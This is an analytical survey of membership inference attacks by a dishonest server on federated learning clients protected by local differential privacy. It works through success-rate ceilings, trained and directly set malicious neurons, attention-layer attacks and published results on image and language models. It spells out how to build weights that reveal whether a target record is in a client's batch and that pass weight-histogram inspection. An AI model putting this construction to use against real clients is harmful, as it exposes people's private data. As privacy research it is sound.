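How a client uses a fixed budget also affects the overlap. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2023) describes a method in which each client reports only one attribute and spends the whole budget on it, rather than splitting the budget across attributes. Both methods satisfy the same guarantee for the whole record. At ε = 8, two opposite records can be told apart with a success rate of 0.9997 from a single-attribute report, compared with 0.57 under splitting. If the records have the same sign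 on half of their features, the rates are 0.75 and 0.55.

Yue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PQFed*, tested a membership inference attack on image data at different values of ε. Their clients compress each image into 50 features, add Laplace noise to each feature and send the result to a server, which uses it to match clients with similar data. The attack measures the distance between the target's clean features and the nearest noisy record, and classifies the target as a member if the distance is unusually small. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 7–8% of members at ε of 1 or below, about 20% at ε = 10 and all of them at ε = 100, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Yue and colleagues attribute the result at ε = 100 to the distances for members and non-members barely overlapping.

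They set the noise separately for each of the 50 features, however, so a record's total budget is 50 times their stated ε. For two records at opposite ends of the range in every feature, the best attacker would succeed more than 99% of the time even at their ε = 1. Their attack did much worse, partly because real images lie closer together and partly because it used only the nearest noisy record, which often belongs to a different image. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that ε = 1 per feature would protect an unusual image from a stronger attacker.

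### Why the success curve is S-shaped

Experiments often test budgets such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. On this logarithmic scale, the attack's success rate follows an S-shaped curve. At small ε, the attack's advantage over random guessing is roughly proportional to ε and already small, so lowering ε further has little effect. For example, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the maximum success rate only from 0.525 to 0.512. At large ε, the member and non-member values barely overlap, and the success rate is already close to its limit of 1. Most of the change happens in between, where the width of the noise is similar to the distance between the member and non-member values.

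On a linear axis, the ceiling and the Laplace curve are steepest at ε = 0. The curve for k-ary randomised response is still S-shaped, because the true value is rarely reported until e^ε is comparable to *k*. It is steepest at ε = ln(k − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,024 values, and doubling the number of values raises this point by about 0.7. When the budget is split over features, the ε needed for a given success rate grows with the square root of the number of features.

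| What the client reports | ε at which the best attacker reaches 0.75 | ε at which the best attacker reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One randomised bit (the ceiling) | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| One value with Laplace noise | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| One value out of 1,024 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 512 signs that share the budget | 31 | 74 |

The rows assume the pair of records that is easiest to tell apart, so ordinary pairs need an even larger ε to reach the same success rate. For some mechanisms, the success rate never reaches 1, however large ε is. In binary local hashing, the client randomly assigns each possible value to 0 or 1, applies randomised response to the bit for its own value, and sends the assignment along with the noisy bit. Two candidates get the same bit about half the time, and an attacker then can't tell them apart from the report. The best success rate for a given pair is therefore about 0.75.

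Arcolezi and Gambs found similar differences between mechanisms. They attacked eight of them a million times at each setting, with 25 to 200 possible values, and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the results. At a stated ε of 2, this estimate was close to 2 for k-ary randomised response but about 1 or less for several other mechanisms. For binary local hashing, it stayed below 1 even at a stated ε of 10. Their attacks tried to guess the exact value, and they note that stronger attacks might narrow the gaps.

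The formulas can also show when a reported result needs an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found success rates near 100% at ε of about 5 to 6 on images protected by k-ary randomised response. If the client randomised a single value from a domain of 1,024, no attacker could exceed 64% at ε = 6. A 97% success rate at that budget requires either a domain of at most about 25 values or several randomised values per record, each with its own budget.

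## How do the values of an attacker-trained neuron change with epsilon?

In the Laplace example, the member's clean value was +1 and the non-member's was −1 at every budget. A dishonest server can instead train a neuron for each target and each ε, so that its value tends to be positive for noisy versions of the target and negative for other records. The 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues did this with images at budgets from 1 to 10 and plotted how the two sets of values move apart.

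### A neuron that responds to one record

The attack needs a neuron that only the target can activate, so that the neuron's gradient is non-zero exactly when the target is in the batch. The server answers "member" whenever the gradient is non-zero, however small.

A neuron in the first layer cannot do this for every possible input. Take two records on opposite sides of the target *t*, one at *t* + *c* and the other at *t* − *c*. The neuron's weighted sum is linear, so its value at *t* is the average of its values at the two neighbours:

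$$w \cdot t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,w \cdot (t+c) + w \cdot (t-c)\,\big]$$

If the sum is positive at *t*, it must be positive for at least one neighbour, and that neighbour also activates the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues use this contradiction to rule out a single linear layer. Adding a constant to the sum doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the same averaging argument applies.

The proof needs neighbours on both sides of the target, which real data may not contain. With 512 numbers per record, a flat boundary can often separate one record from a few hundred others. If all embeddings had the same length, a neuron whose weights equal the target's numbers would produce its largest sum for the target, and a suitable constant would keep it inactive for all other records. The proof therefore shows that no linear neuron works on all possible inputs, but not how well one would do on photos.

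With two layers, the server can build a neuron that responds only to records near the target. Suppose a record is a single number and the target is 2. Three first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(x − 3), and a second-layer neuron adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1. The result is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 3 and stays there. Each first-layer neuron responds to every number above its threshold, but the second-layer neuron responds only to numbers between 1 and 3. Because its value changes continuously, it also responds to near neighbours of the target such as 2.1. The server only has to make the region small enough that other people's records rarely fall into it.

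In the attack, the value of the chosen neuron for a record *x* is

$$v(x) = h \cdot \text{ReLU}(Wx)$$

where *W* holds the weights of the first-layer neurons and *h* the weights with which the second layer combines them. The server finds *W* and *h* by ordinary training. It labels the target 1, labels a sample of other records from the same population 0, and trains the neuron to predict the label. A sigmoid function turns *v* into a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds 0.5 exactly when *v* is positive, so correct predictions also give *v* the right sign.

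The attacker deliberately overfits the network to one example, and extra neurons make this easier. Without LDP, Nguyen and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on all three datasets with as few as five first-layer neurons. On the face photos, training took 3,585 passes through the data with five neurons and 297 with 2,000. On small images of objects and animals, it took 309 and 44 passes, respectively. The server then sends out the trained weights inside an otherwise normal model, and the attack takes only one round of federated learning.

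### Training on noisy copies

A neuron fitted to the clean target is of little use against LDP. The client randomises the target before computing the gradient, and the randomised version usually falls outside the small region around the original where the neuron activates, so the neuron stays inactive even though the target is in the batch.

To account for the noise, the server can train the neuron on noisy copies of the target. It may have chosen the mechanism and ε, since Nguyen and colleagues point out that clients with little data usually rely on the server for them. The server runs the mechanism on the target many times with fresh randomness, labels the copies 1, and labels other records 0. The neuron then has to respond to many possible versions of the target. At large ε, these versions lie close together and are easy to enclose. At small ε, they spread over much of the space that other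 people's noisy records occupy.

How far apart can the values get? Suppose that the server trains on equal numbers of noisy copies of the target and noisy copies of other records. The training loss is smallest when the neuron's value for a noisy record *o* equals the logarithm of the odds that it came from the target:

$$v(o) = \ln\frac{\Pr[o \mid \text{target}]}{\Pr[o \mid \text{other record}]}$$

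Under ε-LDP, this logarithm lies between −ε and ε. An ideally trained neuron would have values between −1 and 1 at ε = 1 and could reach ±10 at ε = 10. Both distributions should be close to zero for small budgets and move outwards as ε grows, whereas in the Laplace example only their widths changed. A neuron trained in practice can exceed these limits on the copies it was trained on, but this doesn't help the server on fresh noise.

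### The experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on three public image datasets: CelebA (celebrities' faces), ImageNet (objects and animals) and CIFAR-10 (much smaller images in ten classes). The client's batch held 20 images for CelebA, 64 for ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR-10. They chose 20 for CelebA because it has about 20 photos per person.

The client used BitRand to randomise the 512-number embeddings from a pretrained network, ResNet-18. BitRand writes the numbers in binary and flips bits at random, with a lower chance of flipping the bits that affect each number most. Results with a second mechanism, OME, barely depended on ε. The server used 1,000 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, and trained them on images from each collection's validation set, so it never saw the client's other records.

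Each success rate comes from 10,000 plays of the membership game, so chance alone moves it by at most about one percentage point either way. The study also measured how well a model trained on the randomised data did its intended task. The model had to tell whether a person was smiling for CelebA and name the image's class for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, it sorted images into only ten classes, including golf balls, churches and chain saws, which is far easier than sorting them into the full collection's 1,000.

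### What happens to the neuron's values

Histograms show the chosen neuron's values on CelebA at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 10. At ε = 1, the average is already positive for noisy copies of the target and negative for other noisy records, but the two distributions overlap so heavily that a single value is weak evidence of whether the record was the target. At higher budgets, the target's distribution shifts right, the distribution for other records shifts left, and the overlap shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern on all three datasets.

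The averages differ at ε = 1, but protection can still be strong because 1-LDP keeps the overlap at 0.54 or more. At ε = 3 the minimum overlap is only 0.095, so the actual overlap depends mostly on the images, the mechanism and the server's training.

A second plot shows that judging privacy by eye can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues plotted many noisy copies of one CelebA target among other images using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep similar points together. At ε = 10 the copies form a tight group. At ε = 5 they scatter among the other images and the target looks hidden, but the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. A trained neuron can add up small differences across hundreds of features, and a two-dimensional plot mostly loses those differences.

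### Success rates and accuracy

The attack's success rate follows the histograms. The last column gives the ceiling for any attacker at the stated ε.

| Privacy budget | CelebA | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LDP | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 | 1 |
| ε of 9 or more | about 0.99 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| ε of 5 or more | at least 0.77 | at least 0.77 | at least 0.77 | 0.993 or more |
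| ε of 3 to 4 | at least 0.67 | at least 0.58 | at least 0.62 | 0.953 to 0.982 |

At ε = 9, BitRand hardly hinders the attack. At ε = 3 to 4, the attack does better than guessing on every dataset but is far from reliable. A success rate of 0.58, which is an advantage of 0.16, means the server is right in about 58 of every 100 games, compared with 50 if it guessed.

The model's accuracy on its legitimate task falls as ε shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as acceptable from ε = 5 upwards and severely damaged at ε = 1 to 2. On these datasets, the server won at least 77% of games at the budgets where BitRand left a useful model. At budgets of 3 to 4, the client loses some accuracy and gets partial protection. The 2025 follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues used the same mechanism on CIFAR-10 and found that keeping the success rate below 80% for an attack that sets the weights directly reduced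 accuracy by at least 20%.

This trade-off is specific to the paper's experiments, which passed every image through a general-purpose network not adapted to the task and added noise to 512 numbers at once. A client that sent fewer numbers, or used a mechanism better suited to its data, might keep more accuracy at the same ε. The paper's conclusion that current federated learning gives "virtually no privacy protection for clients" fits its results without LDP and at ε of 9 or more, but is too strong for ε = 3 on ImageNet.

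Nguyen and colleagues compared histograms of normal weights with those of malicious weights trained for ε = 2, 3 and 5. They found the histograms nearly indistinguishable and concluded that a client cannot detect the attack from the distribution of the weights. This narrow test does not show whether a client could detect it by checking how individual neurons behave on its own data. They also considered adding noise to the gradients instead of the records, and argued that the server could average it away over many rounds.

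### Why a larger batch hides the target

The histograms show one record at a time, but the server receives the gradient of a whole batch, in which any non-member can cause a false alarm. If each noisy non-member activates the neuron with probability 1%, independently of the others, the neuron stays inactive for 82% of batches of 20 non-members, 53% of batches of 64, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of batches of 100. A neuron that is 99% accurate on individual non-members therefore gives a false alarm for most batches of 100.

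The whole success rate follows from the same reasoning. Let *a* be the probability that a noisy copy of the target activates the neuron, *q* the probability for a noisy non-member, and *n* the batch size. Without the target, the neuron stays inactive with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With the target, it stays inactive with probability (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting gives the advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = (a - q)\,(1-q)^{n-1}$$

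The first factor is the server's gain from a batch of one, and the second is the chance that no other record activates the neuron. If the target always activates the neuron and *q* is 1%, the success rate is 0.91 for a batch of 20 but 0.68 for a batch of 100. It is also 0.68 if *q* is only 0.1% but the client processes 1,000 records before it replies.

On ImageNet, the true positive rate was high in every setting, but the true negative rate was at most 0.5 when ε was 4 or less, so most of the attack's errors at those budgets were false positives. Where the success rate was 0.58, at most 57% of the samples the attack labeled as members were members, assuming that members and non-members are equally common. Such an attack is poor at identifying a few members with confidence.

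With a batch of 64, a true negative rate of 0.5 corresponds to a *q* of about 1.1%, so even a fairly selective neuron can produce this result. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, however, because the true negative rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.5 with a larger batch, which requires a *q* below 0.7%. The neurons trained on ImageNet must have been less selective for each record.

The training procedure may be part of the reason. In Nguyen and colleagues' description, the records labelled 0 are clean, although the client also randomises its non-members. A neuron trained on noisy targets and clean non-targets could partly be separating noisy records from clean ones. Noisy non-members would then activate it too, giving a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate. The procedure also does not account for the batch size. With a batch of 64, the server could lower the neuron's constant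 term so that it activates less often, which would lose some true positives but cause far fewer false alarms.

The formula also gives a check on the stated ε. LDP requires *a* to be at most e^ε times *q*, so a neuron that often responds to the target must sometimes respond to everyone else. Setting *q* to its smallest permitted value and choosing the best *a* gives the highest success rate that this decision rule can reach:

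| | CelebA, batch of 20 | ImageNet, batch of 64 | CIFAR-10, batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at ε = 3 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Limit at ε = 4 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Measured at ε = 3 to 4 | at least 0.67 | at least 0.58 | at least 0.62 |
| Limit at ε = 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Measured at ε = 5 | 0.80 | at least 0.77 | at least 0.77 |

The measured rates on CIFAR-10 are above the limit at ε = 3, 4 and 5, and the rate on ImageNet is above it at ε = 3. Sampling error is too small to explain a gap of eight points. This rule needs an ε of at least 4.2 per record to reach 0.62 with a batch of 100. Either the randomised embeddings revealed more than the stated budget allows, or the experiments did not follow the game as the paper describes it. The general ceiling of 0.953 at ε = 3 does not reveal the discrepancy because it ignores the other records in the batch.

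A large batch doesn't guarantee protection. The limit applies to a server that only checks whether one neuron's gradient is zero. A server that also looked at the gradient's size, or at several neurons, could tell some false alarms from true detections. The game also fills the batch with images drawn independently from the whole collection, whereas twenty photos on a real phone may all show its owner. Such photos would activate the neuron more often, making it harder to single out one photo but easier to tell that the owner is in the batch.

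### What the "certified guarantee" certifies

Nguyen and colleagues also present a "certified guarantee of success" for the attack, which they obtain on all three datasets from about ε = 1. This is compatible with a ceiling of 0.731 at ε = 1 because the certificate concerns the neuron's average value.

The certificate requires that the average value be positive over noisy copies of the target, and zero or negative over other noisy records. The server cannot calculate these averages exactly, so it estimates them. For the target it draws 4,000 noisy copies and takes the mean of the neuron's values. It then subtracts a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of independent, bounded draws can stray from the true average:

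$$\text{margin} = \text{range of } v \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2p}}$$

Here *p* is the number of draws and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the mean is still positive after the subtraction, the server can be almost sure that the true average is positive. For the other records, the server adds a margin in the same way and checks that the result is not positive.

With 4,000 draws and the study's δ of 10⁻⁸, the margin is 4.8% of the range. Suppose a neuron's value is +1 for 55% of the noisy copies of the target and −1 for the rest. Its average of 0.10 exceeds the margin, which is 0.096 for a range of 2, so the neuron passes. If the percentages are reversed for other records, it passes that half of the test too. Yet an attacker who sees the neuron's value for a single record is right only 55% of the time. In a batch of 20, at least one non-member would almost always activate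 the neuron, so the attack would be no better than guessing.

The failure probability of 10⁻⁸ is the chance that the estimate of an average is wrong, not the chance that the attack fails. Taking more draws makes the certificate easier to obtain without improving the attack. With 15,000 draws, a neuron with 52.5% accuracy, the highest any attacker can achieve at ε = 0.1, would pass. An ideally trained neuron has averages on the correct sides of zero at every ε above zero, provided that the mechanism reveals any information. Whether it gets a certificate at a small budget depends on how many draws the server makes.

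The idea of certifying an average comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a classifier go wrong. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), the classifier adds noise to its calculation and bases its prediction on the average output over that noise, so a certificate for the average covers the prediction. A federated client instead randomises each record once and computes one gradient. The server gets a single draw from the distribution, so where the average lies matters much less than how much the two distributions overlap.

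The certificate would have to bound success on a single draw, and it doesn't. In *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), two of whom co-wrote the 2023 study, wrote that the earlier attack came with "no theoretical guarantees". They argued that because it depends on a separately trained network, nobody can say in advance how well it will work or how much computation it will take.

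## How do attacks with directly set weights fare as epsilon falls?

In 2024, Vu and colleagues showed that the server can calculate the chosen neuron's weights from the target record with a short formula instead of training them, and that one such attack never fails on unprotected data. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues derived a lower bound on that attack's success rate when the client adds noise. For a batch of 64 records, the bound falls to the rate of random guessing at an ε of about 4, although the attack can still work at that budget.

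### A neuron that measures distance

The attack uses two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before it. Suppose each record *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and the target *T* is the list t₁, …, t_d. The server gives the first layer 2d neurons. For each position *i*, one neuron computes ReLU(xᵢ − tᵢ) and another computes ReLU(tᵢ − xᵢ). At most one of the two is non-zero, and their sum is the gap |xᵢ − tᵢ|. The chosen neuron in the second layer subtracts all the gaps from a small constant τ:

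$$v(x) = \max\Big\{\tau - \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - t_i|,\; 0\Big\}$$

The sum is the distance between the record and the target, so the neuron activates only for records less than τ away from the target. If the target is (2, 5) and τ is 0.5, the record (2.1, 5.2) is 0.3 away and the neuron outputs 0.2. The record (3, 5) is 1 away, so the neuron outputs zero. After the client replies, the server checks the gradient of τ, which is non-zero only if some record in the batch activated the neuron.

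If τ is smaller than the distance between any two different records, only the target can activate the neuron, and the attack has an advantage of 1. The server doesn't have to train anything or have a sample of other people's data. Vu and colleagues tested the attack on five language models with batches of 40 texts, including film reviews and tweets, and it always succeeded. They also adapted the trained neuron of the 2023 study to text. The adapted version scored 1.00 on GPT-1, 0.94 on BERT and 0.78 on GPT-2.

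The attack's first layer needs about 1.2 billion weights for a sentence of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by 768 numbers. That is 11 times as many weights as the whole of BERT. A smaller version uses one token's embedding at a time and needs only 1.2 million. It also scored 1.00 on unprotected text, because language models mix information about the whole sentence into each token's embedding.

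The weights are also easy to notice, because the first layer consists of ones, minus ones and zeros, and its constant terms are the target's numbers with plus and minus signs. The server could disguise these values by rescaling the neurons, but most of the weights would still be zero.

### How noise defeats the attack

The records within distance τ of the target form a ball around it. As with the trained neuron, noise can move the target out of this ball, or move another record into it and cause a false alarm.

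Nguyen and colleagues limit the probability of both errors. They assume that the mechanism has a finite number of possible outputs, and they set τ to half the smallest distance between any two of them, so that the balls around different outputs don't overlap. Their bound uses three quantities:

- *n* is the number of records in the client's batch.
- *k* is the number of values that the mechanism can output.
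- *P* is the probability that a record's randomised version falls outside the ball around the original.

The server misses the target with probability at most *P*. A non-member causes a false alarm only if it leaves its own ball and lands in the target's, out of the *k* − 1 others. If the target is equally likely to be any of these, the probability is at most P/(k − 1). Over *n* records, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most nP/(k − 1). Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives

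$$\text{advantage} \;\ge\; 1 - P - \frac{n}{k-1}P \;=\; 1 - \frac{n+k-1}{k-1}\,P$$

The ceiling limits every attacker from above, whereas this lower bound guarantees a minimum for one particular attacker.

Dividing by *k* − 1 suits k-ary randomised response, which spreads its errors evenly over the other values. It is less reliable for BitRand, which mostly changes the least important bits and so tends to leave an embedding near its original value. If real photos also lie close together, a noisy photo can end up matching a similar one more often than the formula allows.

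### A worked example with k-ary randomised response

Under k-ary randomised response, the client reports a wrong value with probability P = (k − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1). Substituting this into the bound gives

$$\text{advantage} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - n}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}$$

For a batch of *n* = 64 records and 1,024 possible values, the exact advantage is (*a* − *q*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *a* and *q* are the probabilities that the target and a non-member activate the neuron.

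| ε | P | Guaranteed advantage | Exact advantage of this attack | Ceiling on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | none | 0.05 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |

The guaranteed success rate is 62% at ε = 6, 86% at ε = 8 and 98% at ε = 10. At ε = 6 the client still reports a wrong value 72% of the time, so the server misses most targets. At ε = 10 the server misses about one target in 23.

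### Why the guarantee disappears below ln n

The lower bound is positive only if ε exceeds ln *n*, which is 3.0 for a batch of 20, 4.2 for 64, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000.

The target is e^ε times as likely as any single non-member to produce the report that activates the neuron. The proof adds up the false-alarm probabilities of all *n* non-members and takes the difference between that total and the probability that the target activates the neuron. When *n* equals e^ε, the difference is zero.

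The attack still works at this point. At ε = 4, the target activates the neuron 5.1% of the time, and the false-alarm probabilities of the 64 non-members add up to 5.9%, so the lower bound on the server's advantage is slightly negative. But the proof ignores that other records can also activate the neuron when the target is in the batch. The server answers "member" in 10.5% of the games with the target and 5.8% of those without it, so its advantage is about 0.05.

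The difference between the attack's exact advantage and its lower bound matters more when there are fewer possible values. If *k* is 128 instead of 1,024, the exact advantage at ε = 4 is 0.21, although the lower bound is still below zero. The attack can therefore still work against a client that sets ε below ln *n*, even though the bound no longer guarantees it.

### The attention version

Many models use self-attention layers, and a federated project may train only those. A self-attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, such as the embeddings of an image's patches, and replaces each with a weighted average of the whole sequence, giving more weight to vectors similar to the one being replaced. Several heads do this in parallel with different weights. Nguyen and colleagues call each vector a pattern, and the attacker looks for one pattern that belongs to the target.

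The server first uses a parameter β to make the heads very sensitive to similarity. Each pattern then gives nearly all its weight to itself and comes out almost unchanged. The server also makes one head, the filtering head, remove the target's direction from every pattern before comparing it with the others. The comparison head removes a random direction instead.

Suppose the sequence consists of the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the target is (1, 0, 0), and β is 10. The filtering head sets the first number to zero before the comparison. This does not change the second pattern, which remains far more similar to itself than to the others, so the head returns it almost unchanged. The target becomes (0, 0, 0), which is equally similar to every pattern, so the head returns the average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The comparison head still returns roughly (1, 0, 0) for the target.

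The layer subtracts one head's output from the other's and ignores differences smaller than a threshold γ. A difference remains only if the target is present, and the server detects that difference by checking whether the gradient of the output weights is non-zero. Two more heads repeat the subtraction in the opposite order, because ReLU would erase a negative difference.

### Why large noise hides the difference

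Under LDP, the filtering head receives the target plus noise. Removing the target's direction removes the target, but only the part of the noise that lies in that direction. The remaining noise is similar to the noisy target because the noisy target contains it.

In an embedding with hundreds of numbers, random noise points mostly in directions that the other patterns don't share. We can imitate this in the example by giving each pattern a fourth number that is zero in the clean data. Suppose noise changes only the target, from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0.1). The filtering head then compares (0, 0, 0, 0.1) with each pattern. With β = 10, it gives the noisy target about 1.1 times as much weight as each of the other two patterns, so its output is still close to the average and the attack works. If the noise changes the fourth number to 0.7 instead, the noisy target gets about 130 times as much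 weight as each of the others. The filtering head then returns it almost unchanged, as the comparison head does, so the difference between their outputs disappears.

A smaller β makes the filtering head less sensitive to leftover noise. Vu and colleagues found that a large β kept the attack accurate on unprotected film reviews, even with a batch of 500 sentences. Under LDP, Nguyen and colleagues found that raising β made the attack less successful. For images, they used values between 0.01 and 0.07, choosing smaller values when there was more noise. But if β is too small, the heads no longer return ordinary patterns unchanged.

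### The lower bound for attention and its assumptions

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the attention attack:

$$\text{advantage} \;\ge\; p + p^{\,2nN} - b - 1$$

Here *N* is the number of patterns in each record, and *p* is the probability that one random pattern has only a small component in the direction of another. The term *b* is the probability that a noisy pattern lies so close to the average that the server can't tell the two apart. More noise raises *b*, but ε doesn't appear in the formula. Evaluating the formula for a given ε requires knowing how much noise the mechanism adds and how the data are distributed.

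The exponent makes the bound very sensitive to batch size. An image of 49 patches in a batch of 10 gives an exponent of 980. Even if *p* is 0.999, the second term is 0.38 for that batch and 0.02 for a batch of 40, so the guarantee almost vanishes in the larger batch, with or without noise.

The proof also depends on three assumptions:

- **The noise has a maximum size.** Laplace and Gaussian noise have no such maximum. Mechanisms with finitely many outputs do, but it can be as large as the whole range of the data.
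- **The patterns are independent.** The patches of a real photo are not, since neighbouring patches often show the same sky or wall.
- **Noise does not reduce the separation between patterns.** Separation measures how much more similar a pattern is to itself than to the pattern most like it.

Nguyen and colleagues support the third assumption by showing that independent zero-mean noise increases the expected separation between two patterns by the variance of the noise. This holds on average, but the theorem needs every pattern in the data to be well separated, and K-ary randomised response can even make two different patterns identical. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining when the attack works than for predicting how well it will work on a client's photos.

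The calculated bound held up well on artificial one-hot data, in which each pattern has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so distinct patterns are perpendicular. On artificial data made of random points on a sphere, it dropped sharply once the noise passed a threshold, which shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

### Results on images

Nguyen and colleagues tested the fully connected attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small images with 100 classes. As in the 2023 study, ResNet-18 turned each image into 512 numbers. The client's batch held 64 images. Each success rate comes from 4,000 games, so chance moves it by at most about 1.6 percentage points either way.

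The experiments used four mechanisms: BitRand, k-ary randomised response, RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM. RAPPOR, developed at Google, encodes a value as a string of bits and randomises the bits. In dBitFlipPM, developed at Microsoft, the client picks a few possible values at random and gives a noisy yes/no answer on whether each is its own.

On both datasets, the attack's success rate came close to 100% as ε approached 6. Under BitRand on CIFAR-10, keeping the success rate below 80% reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%. K-ary randomised response, RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM preserved more accuracy at small ε, but the attack's success rate approached 100% at ε of 5 to 6. A project that chose a mechanism for its accuracy at a given ε could therefore end up with less protection from this attack.

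They tested the attention attack on vision transformers, using CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The models split each CIFAR-10 image into 49 patches and each ImageNet image into 144, and the client added noise to each patch embedding. The attack's success rate approached 100% from ε = 3 upwards. At ε = 3, the models' accuracy had already suffered badly. The success rate was similar for batches of 10, 20 and 40, although the theoretical guarantee shrinks quickly over that range.

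These results do not show that attention layers leak more than fully connected ones at the same ε. The client randomised one vector per image in one experiment and 49 or 144 in the other, so the same stated ε can correspond to very different total budgets. A success rate near 100% at ε = 3 also exceeds 95.3%, the maximum for a record whose total budget is 3.

### Results on text

Nguyen and colleagues also ran both attacks on four language models, using the same kinds of text as the 2024 study. They note that their analysis of the attention attack may not apply directly to text, because it assumes continuous data and noise, while tokens are discrete. The table shows the average accuracy on BERT across the four text collections.

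| ε | K-ary: fully connected | K-ary: attention | RAPPOR: fully connected | RAPPOR: attention | dBitFlipPM: fully connected | dBitFlipPM: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The attention attack fails first as ε falls. Under k-ary randomised response, it is still accurate at ε = 6 but close to guessing at ε = 4, where the fully connected attack is right 86% of the time. Under RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM, the attention attack is already close to guessing at ε = 6. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it does worse on text than on images because the size of discrete noise is hard to limit.

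Small differences in these tables mean little. On DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the fully connected attack scored 0.50 under dBitFlipPM at ε = 4 and 0.59 at ε = 2. A lower ε adds more noise, which should not help the attacker, so the difference is probably due to chance. Each score for a single mechanism in the 2024 study came from only 120 games, so chance could shift it by about nine percentage points.

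K-ary randomised response gave the weakest protection in most of the comparisons, although all the mechanisms had the same stated ε. One likely reason is that the fully connected attack works best when the target arrives unchanged. LDP limits how often a mechanism can report the true value, because every other input must produce that value at least e^−ε times as often as the true input does. For a given ε and *k* possible values, k-ary randomised response reports the true value as often, on average, as LDP allows.

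The mechanisms also differ when the attacker wants few false positives. Nguyen and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC) of true against false positive rates, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On film reviews at ε = 6, the attention attack reached an AUC of 0.946 against k-ary randomised response, which leaked information even at low false positive rates. RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM kept the attack close to guessing.

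Averaging over mechanisms can mislead. In a 2024 study, Vu and colleagues averaged their results over four mechanisms and found that almost all attacks failed at ε = 5. On BERT, the sentence-level fully connected attack had an average accuracy of 0.67 at that budget, but its accuracy under k-ary randomised response alone was 0.83.

On text, attacks with directly set weights also performed better under noise than attacks with trained weights. Again averaged over the four mechanisms, the sentence-level attack on BERT scored 0.94 at ε = 10 and 0.84 at ε = 7.5, while the adapted 2023 attack scored 0.68 and 0.57. Vu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of training a network to recognise one noisy pattern when the input has many dimensions.

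Attacks on later layers were usually less accurate. At ε = 10, the attention attack's score on BERT fell from 0.86 at the first layer to 0.54 at the last, while the sentence-level attack's score fell from 0.98 to 0.85. More recently, *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* reported near-100% accuracy in most settings for a passive attack, which doesn't alter the weights.

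### The gap between the lower bound, the measurements and the ceiling

When k-ary randomised response is applied to a single value, the mechanism accounts for most of the gap between the lower bound on the attack's success rate and the general ceiling. With 1,024 values and ε = 8, the general ceiling is above 0.999, but no attacker can exceed 0.87 against this mechanism. The formula-based attack is guaranteed 0.86 against a batch of 64, so a better attack could gain very little.

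When a record contains many randomised numbers, the lower bound can be far below what an attacker achieves, because the proof uses the smallest useful ball. If a client randomises each of a record's 512 signs with a budget of 1, 27% of them flip, and the chance that none flips is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The smallest ball therefore almost never catches the target, which makes the lower bound useless.

The attack works almost perfectly with a larger ball. On average, the noisy target differs from the original in 138 signs, while the noisy version of a record that shares half of its signs with the target differs from it in 256. The standard deviation is about 10 in both cases, so a threshold halfway between the averages almost always distinguishes the two. The ceiling allows this because the record's total budget is 512.

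The server in the 2025 experiments exploited this by simulating the client's mechanism on similar data before the attack and using the results to choose τ and γ. The measured success rates are therefore for a stronger attacker than the one in the theorems.

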